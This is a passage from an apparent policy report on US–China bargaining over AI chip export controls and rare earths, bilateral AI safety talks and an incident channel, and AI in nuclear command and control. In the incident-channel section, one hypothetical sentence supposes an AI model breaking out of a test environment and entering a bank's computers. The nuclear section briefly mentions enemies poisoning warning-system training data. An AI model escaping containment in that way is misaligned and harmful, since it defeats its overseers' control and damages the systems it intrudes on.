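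Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping settled the dispute in South Korea on 30 October. Under the terms published by the White House, China would suspend its October controls and the United States would suspend the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November. China's commerce ministry announced the same suspensions. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) lists the other terms as lower American tariffs, Chinese soybean purchases and a crackdown on the chemicals used to make fentanyl. The truce included no AI commitment and left the 2022 chip controls in place.

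China also suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which it had imposed in December 2024, the day after Washington tightened its chip controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moves the end of the American suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027 without mentioning China's side of the deal. Yet Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) reports that China extended its own pause on rare-earth controls by two months on the day the American extension took effect. An export rule that mentions no exchange is therefore weak evidence that none took place.

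### The H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, by the measure used in the export rules. Trump said he had told Xi and that Xi had responded positively, but neither government announced a Chinese concession in return. The announcement came between the autumn truce and Trump's visit to Beijing, so it may have been meant to improve relations, but this is a guess based only on the timing.

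In January 2026, a Commerce Department rule set the terms for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Officials would review export applications case by case instead of presuming they should be denied. Nvidia could send China no more than half as much H200 computing power as it sold to American customers, and buyers had to show that they would not use the chips for military purposes. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the performance of the chips in each shipment, but not the safety of any AI model. The rule imposed these conditions on companies and placed no obligations on the Chinese government.

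Washington cleared about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for up to 75,000 chips each, or about 750,000 in all (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). By July an American trade official said very few had arrived, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them. Trump and Xi discussed AI safety in Beijing in May but signed nothing on it, and the American trade representative said chip controls had not come up.

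The obstacle to H200 sales in 2026 was therefore mainly Beijing, rather than Washington or Chinese AI companies. Beijing may want to protect demand for Chinese chips, avoid depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off, or wait for a better offer. Any of these motives would make chip licences worth less to Chinese negotiators than to the companies that would use the chips. An American offer of more H200s in exchange for an AI commitment would have been weak, because China was refusing the H200s it could already buy.

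### The tightening of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department closed a gap in its controls that had let Chinese companies rent the best American chips in data centres outside China, though they could not freely import them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under American arms embargoes. The stated reason is again security: such companies could use the chips to train models that help design weapons or carry out cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns. Recommendation systems run by online shops and social media companies are exempt.

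The threshold is 12 million units of processing power, or roughly 760 H200s, about a hundredth of what Washington would let a single approved Chinese buyer import. Renting computing power and importing chips both require a licence, so the rules do not contradict each other. But the difference is awkward for a policy based on security, because rented computing power is easier to cut off than imported chips.

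The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. One reason to think it was a bargaining move is that the Commerce Department did not write it. Officials say in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. The Treasury secretary also leads the trade talks with China. An expert quoted in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) said they had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written.

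The timing has other explanations. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley, 2026) calls the rule long-awaited. Huang had resigned from Nvidia on 12 November over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to that scandal. The scandal explains the date at least as well as the summit does, since a government under pressure to act on chip smuggling would have acted that week anyway.

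The rule did not break the truce, whatever its purpose was. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction", and the Shenzhen meeting left the chip dispute unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The leaders did agree on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*). Because the rule tightened chip controls, it can hardly have been a concession to China in return for that agreement. On 24 November, eight days after the American announcement, China extended its suspension of the gallium ban to 27 January 2027 (Wang, 2026, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*).

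The rule may still become a bargaining concession. The law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), notes that data centres already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. That deadline falls in mid-February, about five weeks after the truce expires, so the two governments could settle how strictly to apply the rule while they negotiate an extension.

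### Chips for the Gulf states

The United States has obtained more from countries that have neither their own advanced chips nor control of rare earths. During Trump's visit to the United Arab Emirates in May 2025, the two governments announced plans for a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi using American chips. In return, the Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates, and to align their security rules with American ones to prevent chips from reaching other countries. The White House published both promises.

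The link between chips and investment is less clear in Saudi Arabia's case. In November 2025 its crown prince visited Washington and raised the kingdom's pledged investment in the United States from $600 billion to nearly $1 trillion. The next day the Commerce Department allowed the Saudi company Humain and the Emirati company G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. It required both companies to meet strict security and reporting conditions, but did not say that the chips were in return for the investment.

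An earlier Gulf deal came closest to exchanging technology for an AI commitment. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, which had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. In an agreement they called binding, the two companies assured the US and UAE governments that they would develop and deploy AI securely and responsibly. The promise came from companies rather than a state, and its text is not public, so outsiders cannot judge how strict it is. The deal suggests that a buyer dependent on American technology will accept terms about how it uses AI as well as where its chips go.

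### Clauses that bind trading partners

The United States has also asked other countries to help enforce its controls. In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip sales to most of the world. A country could have doubled its cap by aligning its export controls, technology security and clean energy policies with US policy. This was an unusually direct attempt to tie chips to energy policy. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and never enforced it.

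The Trump administration put the demand into trade agreements instead. In October 2025, Malaysia and Cambodia signed agreements that commit them to align with American export controls and to stop their companies from undermining those controls, in return for relief from some of Trump's tariffs. Cambodia has no significant chip industry, so it gave up little. Malaysia gave up much more freedom because it has large data-centre and chip-packaging industries.

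Malaysia had signed a promise to enforce the controls, but the November 2026 rule still requires licences for advanced chips going there, as well as to Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. American-owned companies there are exempt if they file reports. The bureau also says it will consider import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, a threat of trade penalties after the tariff relief of 2025. Other countries have less reason to promise enforcement if doing so does not spare them new controls.

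### After a control has been traded

A security control is harder to defend once a government has traded it for something else. In July 2025, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) reminded the Commerce Department that it had restricted the H20 because the chips were helping China develop harmful AI, and asked why it was removing the restriction three months later. Bessent answered that Huawei already had an equivalent chip. If so, that would be a sound reason to lift the control, but the United States would also have been offering China something it could make itself.

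The Netherlands and Japan restricted sales of chipmaking machines in 2023 at American urging, at a cost to their own companies. They may see less reason to keep those restrictions if Washington grants exemptions from its own chip controls in exchange for magnets or a share of Nvidia's revenue.

Bargaining over controls also taught Beijing which tactics worked. Several of ChinaFile's contributors thought that China's rare-earth restrictions had given it the upper hand by September 2025. One argued that the threat of new restrictions was making Washington reluctant to expand its chip controls. Washington's suspension of the affiliates rule six weeks after publishing it supports that view. The November 2026 rule is evidence against it, although China may be waiting until the January deadline to respond.

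Both governments have responded by trying to depend less on each other. China has reason to favour its own chipmakers because Washington banned H20 sales to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July and could ban them again. The Pentagon took a stake in the American rare-earth company MP Materials in July 2025 and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Each investment leaves the country making it better off if negotiations fail, so the United States will probably get smaller concessions from China in exchange for chips in a few years than it would now, unless American chips improve faster than Chinese ones.

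Domestic opponents make such trades harder to repeat. According to The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026), Huang had been perhaps the strongest advocate in Washington for selling AI chips to China, and after he resigned, members of Congress used the scandal to promote three bills to restrict technology exports further. If Congress wrote the chip controls into law, Beijing could be more confident that they were not just a bargaining device, but a president would have as little freedom to trade them away as Kissinger had with tariffs under the Jackson–Vanik amendment.

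## United States–China AI talks and the disputes around them, 2021–2026

While the two governments were bargaining over chips and magnets, they also began to discuss AI safety. These discussions have so far continued despite new tariffs and chip controls, but they have not yet been tested by a crisis over Taiwan, the kind of crisis that led Beijing to close other channels to Washington in 2022 and 2024.

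### Climate talks and the 2022 suspensions

President Joe Biden's administration wanted to compete with China on technology while cooperating with it on climate. Its climate envoy, John Kerry, asked Beijing to treat climate separately. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, rejected this on 1 September 2021 by video link with Kerry, who was in Tianjin. Wang said Washington hoped climate cooperation could be an oasis in the relationship, but that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert too.

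Wang's warning had no effect for most of a year. In November 2021, the two governments issued a joint declaration at the Glasgow climate conference, although they had settled none of their other disputes. They promised to set up a working group, and China promised a national plan to cut methane. Wang may have meant the warning as a bargaining position, or Beijing may have wanted a success in Glasgow.

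On 2 August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, flew to Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. Three days later China's foreign ministry announced eight countermeasures. It cancelled calls between regional military commanders, annual talks on defence policy and talks on safety at sea. It also suspended climate talks, as well as cooperation on drugs, illegal migration, cross-border crime and legal assistance. Washington wanted most of this contact at least as much as Beijing did, so withdrawing it was a useful punishment. John Kerry, the US climate envoy, complained that suspending climate talks punished the world rather than the United States.

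The table shows how long the main channels stayed shut, including the arms control talks that China suspended two years later.

| Channel | Closed | Reopened | Time shut | What came before the reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | August 2022 | November 2022 | 3 months | Biden and Xi met in Bali |
| Cooperation on drugs | August 2022 | November 2023 | 15 months | Biden and Xi met in California; Washington lifted a trade restriction |
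| Defence policy talks | August 2022 | January 2024 | 17 months | The California meeting |
| Talks on safety at sea | August 2022 | April 2024 | 20 months | The California meeting |
| Calls between regional commanders | August 2022 | September 2024 | 25 months | The California meeting |
| Arms control talks | July 2024 | Not before Biden left office in January 2025 | At least 6 months | |

The figure for climate understates the delay. Biden and Xi agreed in Bali on 14 November 2022 to resume climate talks, but in February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and Kerry did not get to Beijing until July. The working group promised in Glasgow began work only after a further agreement in November 2023, two years late.

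Washington also postponed a planned visit to Beijing by Secretary of State Antony Blinken because of the balloon. When Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart just after the United States shot the balloon down, Beijing declined. The two defence ministries had had a direct telephone link since 2008, but it did not help because Beijing was unwilling to talk.

In each case a meeting between the two presidents did more to reopen the channels than any change over Taiwan. Washington did not promise to stop congressional visits or arms sales. It also kept its sanctions on General Li Shangfu, which China had cited in refusing a meeting of defence ministers in June 2023. That obstacle disappeared when Xi removed Li in October for other reasons. Beijing therefore got little of what it had demanded, though it may have made later visitors to Taiwan more cautious.

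Cooperation on drugs was an exception, because Washington made an export-control concession to restore it after Beijing had cut it off. American officials wanted China to act against companies selling the ingredients of fentanyl, the opioid behind most American overdose deaths. The day after the California meeting in November 2023, the Commerce Department took a Chinese police forensic institute off the Entity List, where it had put the institute in 2020 over repression in Xinjiang. China had long complained about the listing.

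That is the hostage problem in practice, and an AI channel would be open to the same treatment.

### Arms control talks and arms for Taiwan

In November 2023, American and Chinese officials held their first nuclear arms control talks in nearly five years, in Washington. On 17 July 2024, China's foreign ministry said it would not discuss a second round, and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. The sales the United States had approved in June included attack drones worth about $360 million.

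The arms sales to Taiwan may have been partly a pretext for suspending the nuclear talks. China has far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States and had never been keen to discuss them, since talks could reveal how many it was building. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes months of Chinese resistance to any nuclear talks. China also left other channels open. Its southern regional commander held his first call with his American counterpart in September 2024, two months after the suspension. If the arms sales had been the whole reason, China would more obviously have stopped the military calls.

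The talks were still suspended that November when Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans, not AI, would decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Leaders can evidently reach an understanding while official talks are suspended, but they meet only a few times a year and cannot do the detailed work that officials do.

### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi had also agreed in California to start government talks on AI, and the two delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which brought technical experts and wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems. A diplomat responsible for North America led the Chinese delegation. American officials had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over export controls. The Chinese delegation raised them anyway, and Beijing's account of the meeting stressed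 its stern objection to American restrictions on Chinese AI.

The two governments disagreed about what the talks were for. The Americans treated safety and chips as separate subjects. The Chinese thought the United States could not expect a purely technical conversation about AI risk while it was denying China chips.

On the same day, Biden announced sharply higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars, solar cells and semiconductors. The meeting still went ahead, so to that extent the governments kept AI separate from trade. But they issued no joint statement, set no date for another meeting and did not hold one while Biden was president.

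Possible explanations include the quarrel over Taiwan that summer and the American election in November. Beijing may also have seen nothing to gain from the talks. If it had come to Geneva mainly to get export controls relaxed, the American refusal to discuss them removed its reason to return. Keeping AI separate from trade protected the first meeting from the tariff dispute, but it may have prevented a second.

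### Beijing, May 2026

The next serious discussion came two years later, when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Some reports described a signed agreement on AI safety, while others said the leaders had signed nothing.

Both governments' later actions fit only the second version. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed AI guardrails and Nvidia's chips, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). The Next Web read his remarks as a sign that the subject was on the agenda, rather than as an announcement of policy. In September, Trump said he expected no move towards guardrails and wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He would be unlikely to say this if he had signed a safety pact four months earlier. The governments also did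 not announce that they would establish a dialogue on AI until September.

The confusion is understandable because the summit produced general language that each side described differently. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the summit as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry, but also mentioned a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, saw "a mutually useful ambiguity" in the two governments' accounts, finding that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine.

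Whether the leaders discussed AI safety and chips together is less clear. The American trade representative said that chip controls had not come up, whereas Trump said that Nvidia's chips had. These accounts could both be true if the presidents discussed sales of the H200 chip but not the export controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was not on the White House's first list of 16 business leaders for the trip, but he boarded the president's plane when it refuelled in Alaska, according to Fudan University.

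Analysts also disagree about whether talks on chips and rare earths advanced together. The Next Web thought the two issues were part of the same negotiation but did not advance together in Beijing. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from DigiChina at Stanford University, one contributor described the easing of American chip controls and China's suspension of its mineral controls as parts of a six-month de-escalation. Neither account includes a Chinese promise about AI safety in the exchange.

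By then, AI itself was causing disputes. American developers accused Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a cheap model on the output of an expensive one, and Washington was trying to stop it. Weeks before the summit, Beijing had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Climate negotiators in 2021 faced no comparable fight over who emitted more carbon. Officials who want to keep AI safety separate from other disputes also have to separate it from the competition over AI itself.

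### New York and Washington, September 2026

On 20 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the American trade representative met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng at the New York headquarters of JPMorgan Chase. They met to prepare agreements on trade, AI and critical minerals for Xi's visit to Washington four days later, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). The most urgent issue was the trade truce, which would expire on 10 November unless they extended it. The United States also wanted more rare-earth magnets.

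The AI dialogue in New York was the first under the trade consultation mechanism, Global Times reported, though the two governments had held AI talks in Geneva two years earlier. The New York meeting was the eighth round of trade consultations, so the governments added AI to a long-running negotiation in which each already had outstanding demands.

Moving AI to this forum changed who led the talks. Security officials and diplomats had led them in 2024, but in 2026 the Treasury led the American side. Its secretary was also negotiating tariffs and, as the November chip rule later showed, was involved in export controls.

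Placing AI talks under the trade mechanism may give them some protection from disputes over Taiwan, but it may also expose them more to disputes over tariffs and lead either government to use them as leverage. Economic channels have survived disputes over Taiwan better than security channels have. China's list of countermeasures in August 2022 did not include any economic talks. In August 2024, a month after China suspended arms control talks, American and Chinese financial officials met in Shanghai as planned. But the trade channel has failed too. When each government raised its tariffs on the other above 100 per cent in April 2025, about a month passed before their negotiators met.

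Trump and Xi sounded far apart on AI when they met on 24 September. Trump had written that morning that leaving AI alone was "China's position also". Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) interpreted this as some openness to setting boundaries, and described the meeting as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

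Two days later both governments announced the incident channel and a further AI dialogue in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports them alongside the trade and military items from the same summit, and *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, confirms both. These are the best-documented results of the 2026 meetings on AI because both sides announced them.

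Trump's dislike of guardrails did not block the incident channel, because the channel does not restrict what any company builds. Neither government seems to have needed a concession in return for it. Washington had proposed the channel, and Beijing had its own reasons to want warning of a dangerous American model. When an agreement already benefits both sides, linking it to tariffs only makes it more likely to fail.

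Events in the AI industry also explain the timing, independently of trade. Earlier that month, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both said they were slowing their companies' development of AI, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). In the week of the summit, OpenAI called on governments to set up secure channels for sharing information about threats. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but that their faith in AI as a source of national strength made bolder joint action very difficult.

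According to the White House, the two sides also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Chinese officials have not taken this very seriously. When China's foreign ministry said on 29 September that it was willing to continue the exchanges, Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) still called them a dialogue on AI.

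### What the governments have said about the incident channel

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that each government would be able to alert the other directly to serious incidents. Bessent also expected the two governments to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in control. He said the plan was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

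He talked about tariff cuts, farm purchases and a new investment board in the same speech, but did not make any of them a condition of the AI work.

A week later, no public statement had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments also had not explained how serious an incident must be before one of them reports it. Suppose a Chinese company's model broke out of a test environment and entered an American bank's computers for an hour. Without an agreed threshold, a cautious official might report that at once, another might wait to see whether the bank noticed, and neither would be breaking a promise.

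Both governments could have private answers to these questions. If they do not, the channel is mainly an intention so far, and its survival through the autumn is little evidence of how it would work in a crisis. In February 2023 China refused a call on the defence ministries' telephone link, which it had never cancelled, even among its countermeasures of August 2022. That is the more worrying precedent, because a promise never to suspend the AI channel would likewise not oblige either government to answer it.

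### Shenzhen, November 2026

The United States tightened its controls on rented computing power on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the annual APEC summit. This was the closest the AI talks had come to a test of whether they could continue despite a dispute over chips. The meeting went ahead, lasted about an hour and produced more public language on AI than either of the two earlier meetings.

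Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", BigGo Finance reported. Without a definition, the guardrails do not yet require anything of developers. On the same day, Trump said that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

The next day, Bessent made the more specific claim that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he listed this among the main achievements of the trip. The agreement he described is broader than the nuclear understanding reached in Lima because it also covers conventional weapons. But "major" is open to interpretation, and a person approving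 hundreds of computer-selected targets an hour would meet the requirement that humans take part.

The Chinese account does not confirm either point. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and make sure it always stays under human control. The report does not mention minimum guardrails or military decisions. Xi's words are compatible with what Bessent described, and Beijing may have agreed to it at the meeting, but so far the evidence for a promise on military AI comes only from the American side.

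The same report shows how AI fits into the wider relationship. Trump named farm products, energy and super intelligence together as areas for cooperation. Xi warned that Washington must keep doing the right thing on Taiwan to avoid serious trouble between the two countries, and his sentence on AI comes a little later in the same paragraph. He did not say that the AI talks depended on Taiwan, just as Wang Yi had not said that any particular climate meeting did.

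The leaders left most of the trade questions open, including the dispute over rare earths. Officials had said before the trip that they would not announce the planned tariff cuts. According to Ng, the Board of Trade, which is responsible for the cuts, had held its first meeting only on 13 November, by video. BigGo Finance reports that the presidents agreed to maintain the truce, which runs until 10 January 2027, but they did not announce an extension. They will probably take up the tariff cuts and the extension at their fourth meeting of the year, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

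It is not clear whether the AI dialogue planned for November took place as a separate meeting. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. Neither Xinhua's report of the summit nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mention a round of talks between officials. The two presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), and AI could be part of it.

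### A shared agenda without a visible exchange

The two governments have linked AI to trade by discussing both in the same meetings, led by the same officials. There is no good public evidence that they have exchanged concessions on one for concessions on the other. If Beijing had made its position on guardrails depend on lower tariffs, it would have had little reason to let Trump announce progress on guardrails in Shenzhen while the tariff cuts were still pending. A private bargain remains possible, since the 2025 exchange of chips for magnets became public only when American officials chose to talk about it.

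Bessent went further and presented compartmentalization as policy, at least on the US side. He said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding on military decisions, telling the broadcaster CNBC that it had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he defended the new chip rules and spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

The AI talks also continued when chip controls tightened, but this was an easier test than it looks because China was hosting the Pacific summit and would have embarrassed itself by calling off the meeting with Trump. Beijing could also still respond to the controls when the truce runs out in January.

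China has not usually responded to chip controls by suspending talks. Washington introduced its first big set of controls in October 2022, and five weeks later Xi agreed in Bali to reopen climate talks. It tightened them in October 2023, and four weeks later Xi agreed in California to restore military contacts and start talks on AI. When Washington tightened them again in December 2024, Beijing responded with its ban on gallium and other minerals. On this record, Beijing answers restrictions on technology with restrictions on minerals, and suspends talks only over Taiwan. Three episodes are not many, but the pattern would explain why the AI talks were not damaged in November.

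The main danger may instead be a link between the AI talks and US arms sales to Taiwan. The Heritage Foundation (2026) reported that in September the White House was still reviewing an arms package for Taiwan worth more than $14 billion, and it expected Beijing to seek a longer delay. The package is worth nearly forty times as much as the drones that Washington approved shortly before China suspended arms control talks in 2024. Trump has called such sales "a very good negotiating chip". If he is holding the package back to keep his meetings with Xi on course, the AI talks are benefiting from a concession on Taiwan, even though nobody has described the concession as being made in exchange for them.

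An arms sale would not necessarily end the talks. Washington approved about $11 billion of weapons for Taiwan in December 2025. China responded with military exercises and sanctions on American defence companies, but it kept to the trade truce and received Trump in Beijing five months later. However, the truce mattered much more to China than an AI dialogue with no agreed text does. If Beijing wanted to protest the $14 billion package without damaging its own economy, suspending the AI dialogue would be one of the easier ways to do it.

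## AI in nuclear arms control and strategic stability talks

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, even though China had suspended nuclear arms control talks four months earlier. Some analysts now want to bring AI into talks on strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons. AI and strategic stability are closely connected in substance, but attempts to limit China's nuclear weapons had failed for years before AI came up.

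### How AI could raise nuclear risks

Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack and order or prevent the use of nuclear weapons. Armed forces could use AI in nuclear command and control to sort data from radars and satellites, suggest responses to a commander and choose targets.

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile fired from a submarine near the coast could take less than half as long. AI might give leaders more time by identifying a launch sooner. But *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singaporean research school RSIS, argues that very fast AI recommendations could also leave less time for deliberation and diplomacy. Officers under pressure may trust a machine's advice because it looks more objective than a colleague's.

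The advice could also be wrong. Developers have no records of real nuclear missile attacks to train a warning system on, so a system that does well in simulations may fail in use. RSIS adds that an enemy could secretly corrupt the training data to make the system ignore certain threats. Older technology has also made serious errors. In 1983 Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles.

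Even a very accurate system could mislead a commander. Suppose it examines 1,000 harmless but suspicious signals a year and mistakes one for an attack. If the chance of a real attack in any year is one in 1,000, there will be about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. A commander who knew only that the system was right 99.9 per cent of the time might conclude that an alarm was almost certainly real.

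AI could also threaten forces that survive by hiding, such as submarines and truck-mounted missiles, because it can search satellite images and sonar recordings much faster than people can. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and expects an enemy to find and destroy 90 per cent of them in a first strike, leaving ten to retaliate. If better software raises the enemy's success rate to 97 per cent, only three survive. The country would then need about 333 launchers to expect ten survivors, or it could plan to fire before the enemy's missiles arrived. These figures are invented, but they show how AI could lead to larger arsenals and more hurried decisions even if no machine controlled a nuclear weapon.

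### Three possible agreements

Governments could include AI in a wider nuclear agreement, trade limits on AI for limits on nuclear weapons, or promise that people will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

| Agreement | What the parties exchange | Likely objectors | What others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-control rule | Identical promises | Nuclear powers that do not want outsiders to define "control" | Published policies, but very little inside the systems |
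| Wider nuclear agreement that includes AI | Concessions across warheads, missile defence, test notices and AI | China over warheads, Russia over Ukraine, the United States over missile defence | Launchers and missile tests, and warheads if inspectors have access |
| AI limits for nuclear limits | One country's restraint on AI for another's restraint on weapons | Armed forces on both sides, and AI developers | The nuclear half far better than the AI half |

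Governments give up little by accepting a human-control rule, so none needs compensation for doing so. But the rule is weak because "control" is vague. An officer with 30 seconds to confirm a machine's recommendation is technically in control. Foreign inspectors would struggle to verify even this minimal control, because governments keep these systems secret and isolated, and operators could change the software after an inspection.

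An agreement that covers more subjects would let countries trade concessions across subjects, but a dispute over any one of them could block the rest. The American missile defence project Golden Dome threatens to start a new arms race, according to Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026). Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) notes that Russia has set a change in American support for Ukraine as a condition for further steps on nuclear risk. An AI clause in the same agreement could then fail because of a dispute over Ukraine.

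In the launcher example, China could avoid building 233 extra launchers if the United States gave up the better tracking software, provided China believed the American promise to do so. China could not see American software the way American satellites could count Chinese launchers, so a cautious Chinese planner would build the launchers anyway. Neither government is known to have proposed trading AI limits for nuclear limits in this way. The closest precedent is Gorbachev's offer at Reykjavik to cut missiles in return for limits on missile defence, which failed because Reagan valued the new technology too much. Trump might react the same way, since he has called for American "global dominance" in AI.

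### The Lima statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Their statement set no rules for warning systems or targeting and did not define human control.

The United States had wanted such a statement for some time. In 2022 it committed, together with Britain and France, to keeping humans in control, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. China had a chance to do so in September 2024 at a summit in Seoul on the responsible military use of AI. The summit was part of a series that has been one of the main forums on the subject since 2023, along with the United Nations, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. About 60 governments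 endorsed the Seoul document, but China did not.

The Seoul document called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, which would include an AI system that warns a president of incoming missiles. The Lima wording covers only the decision itself. China may have accepted this narrower promise because it did not cover warning systems. It may also have had other objections to the Seoul document or preferred to make the promise directly to Washington.

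The Lima statement does not seem to have depended on progress on other issues. The two presidents made it without resuming arms control talks or settling the dispute over Taiwan, and neither government announced a concession in return.

### The General Assembly vote

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution, proposed by Mexico, on AI in nuclear command and control. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until countries have eliminated all nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear powers to publish policies ruling out machines that could start a nuclear attack by themselves, and to explain voluntarily how they carry out those policies.

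The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed country supported the resolution. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

The American vote seems odd because the United States already claimed to follow the policy that the Assembly was demanding. In their *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the possible benefits of AI, but repeated their commitment to human control of all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. The Trump administration thus endorsed the wider wording that China had declined in Seoul, while opposing a similar demand from the Assembly.

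According to RSIS, Russia argued that it was premature for the Assembly to take up the subject before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves, and China's reasons were similar to those of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan thought the text ignored AI risks outside command systems and differences in how countries run those systems and how much they disclose.

Some countries without nuclear weapons had doubts. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland voted in favour but complained that one paragraph confused general computer faults with dangers specific to AI. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that Mexico had weakened the text to attract nuclear powers, which still rejected it.

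The United States was also becoming more hostile to global rules on military AI in general. It supported a wider resolution on the subject in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, saying it might lead towards a "global governance regime" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). That objection to the wider resolution also helps explain why Washington would rather state its own nuclear policy than accept one from the Assembly.

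### The end of New START

The chance to add AI to an existing nuclear treaty between the largest powers ended in February 2026, when New START expired. The treaty, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. It also limited missiles and launchers and provided for verification, as its chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, explained in Stanford FSI's *Arms Control Is Not Dead Yet*. Verification had broken down before the treaty expired, because inspections stopped during the pandemic and President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023.

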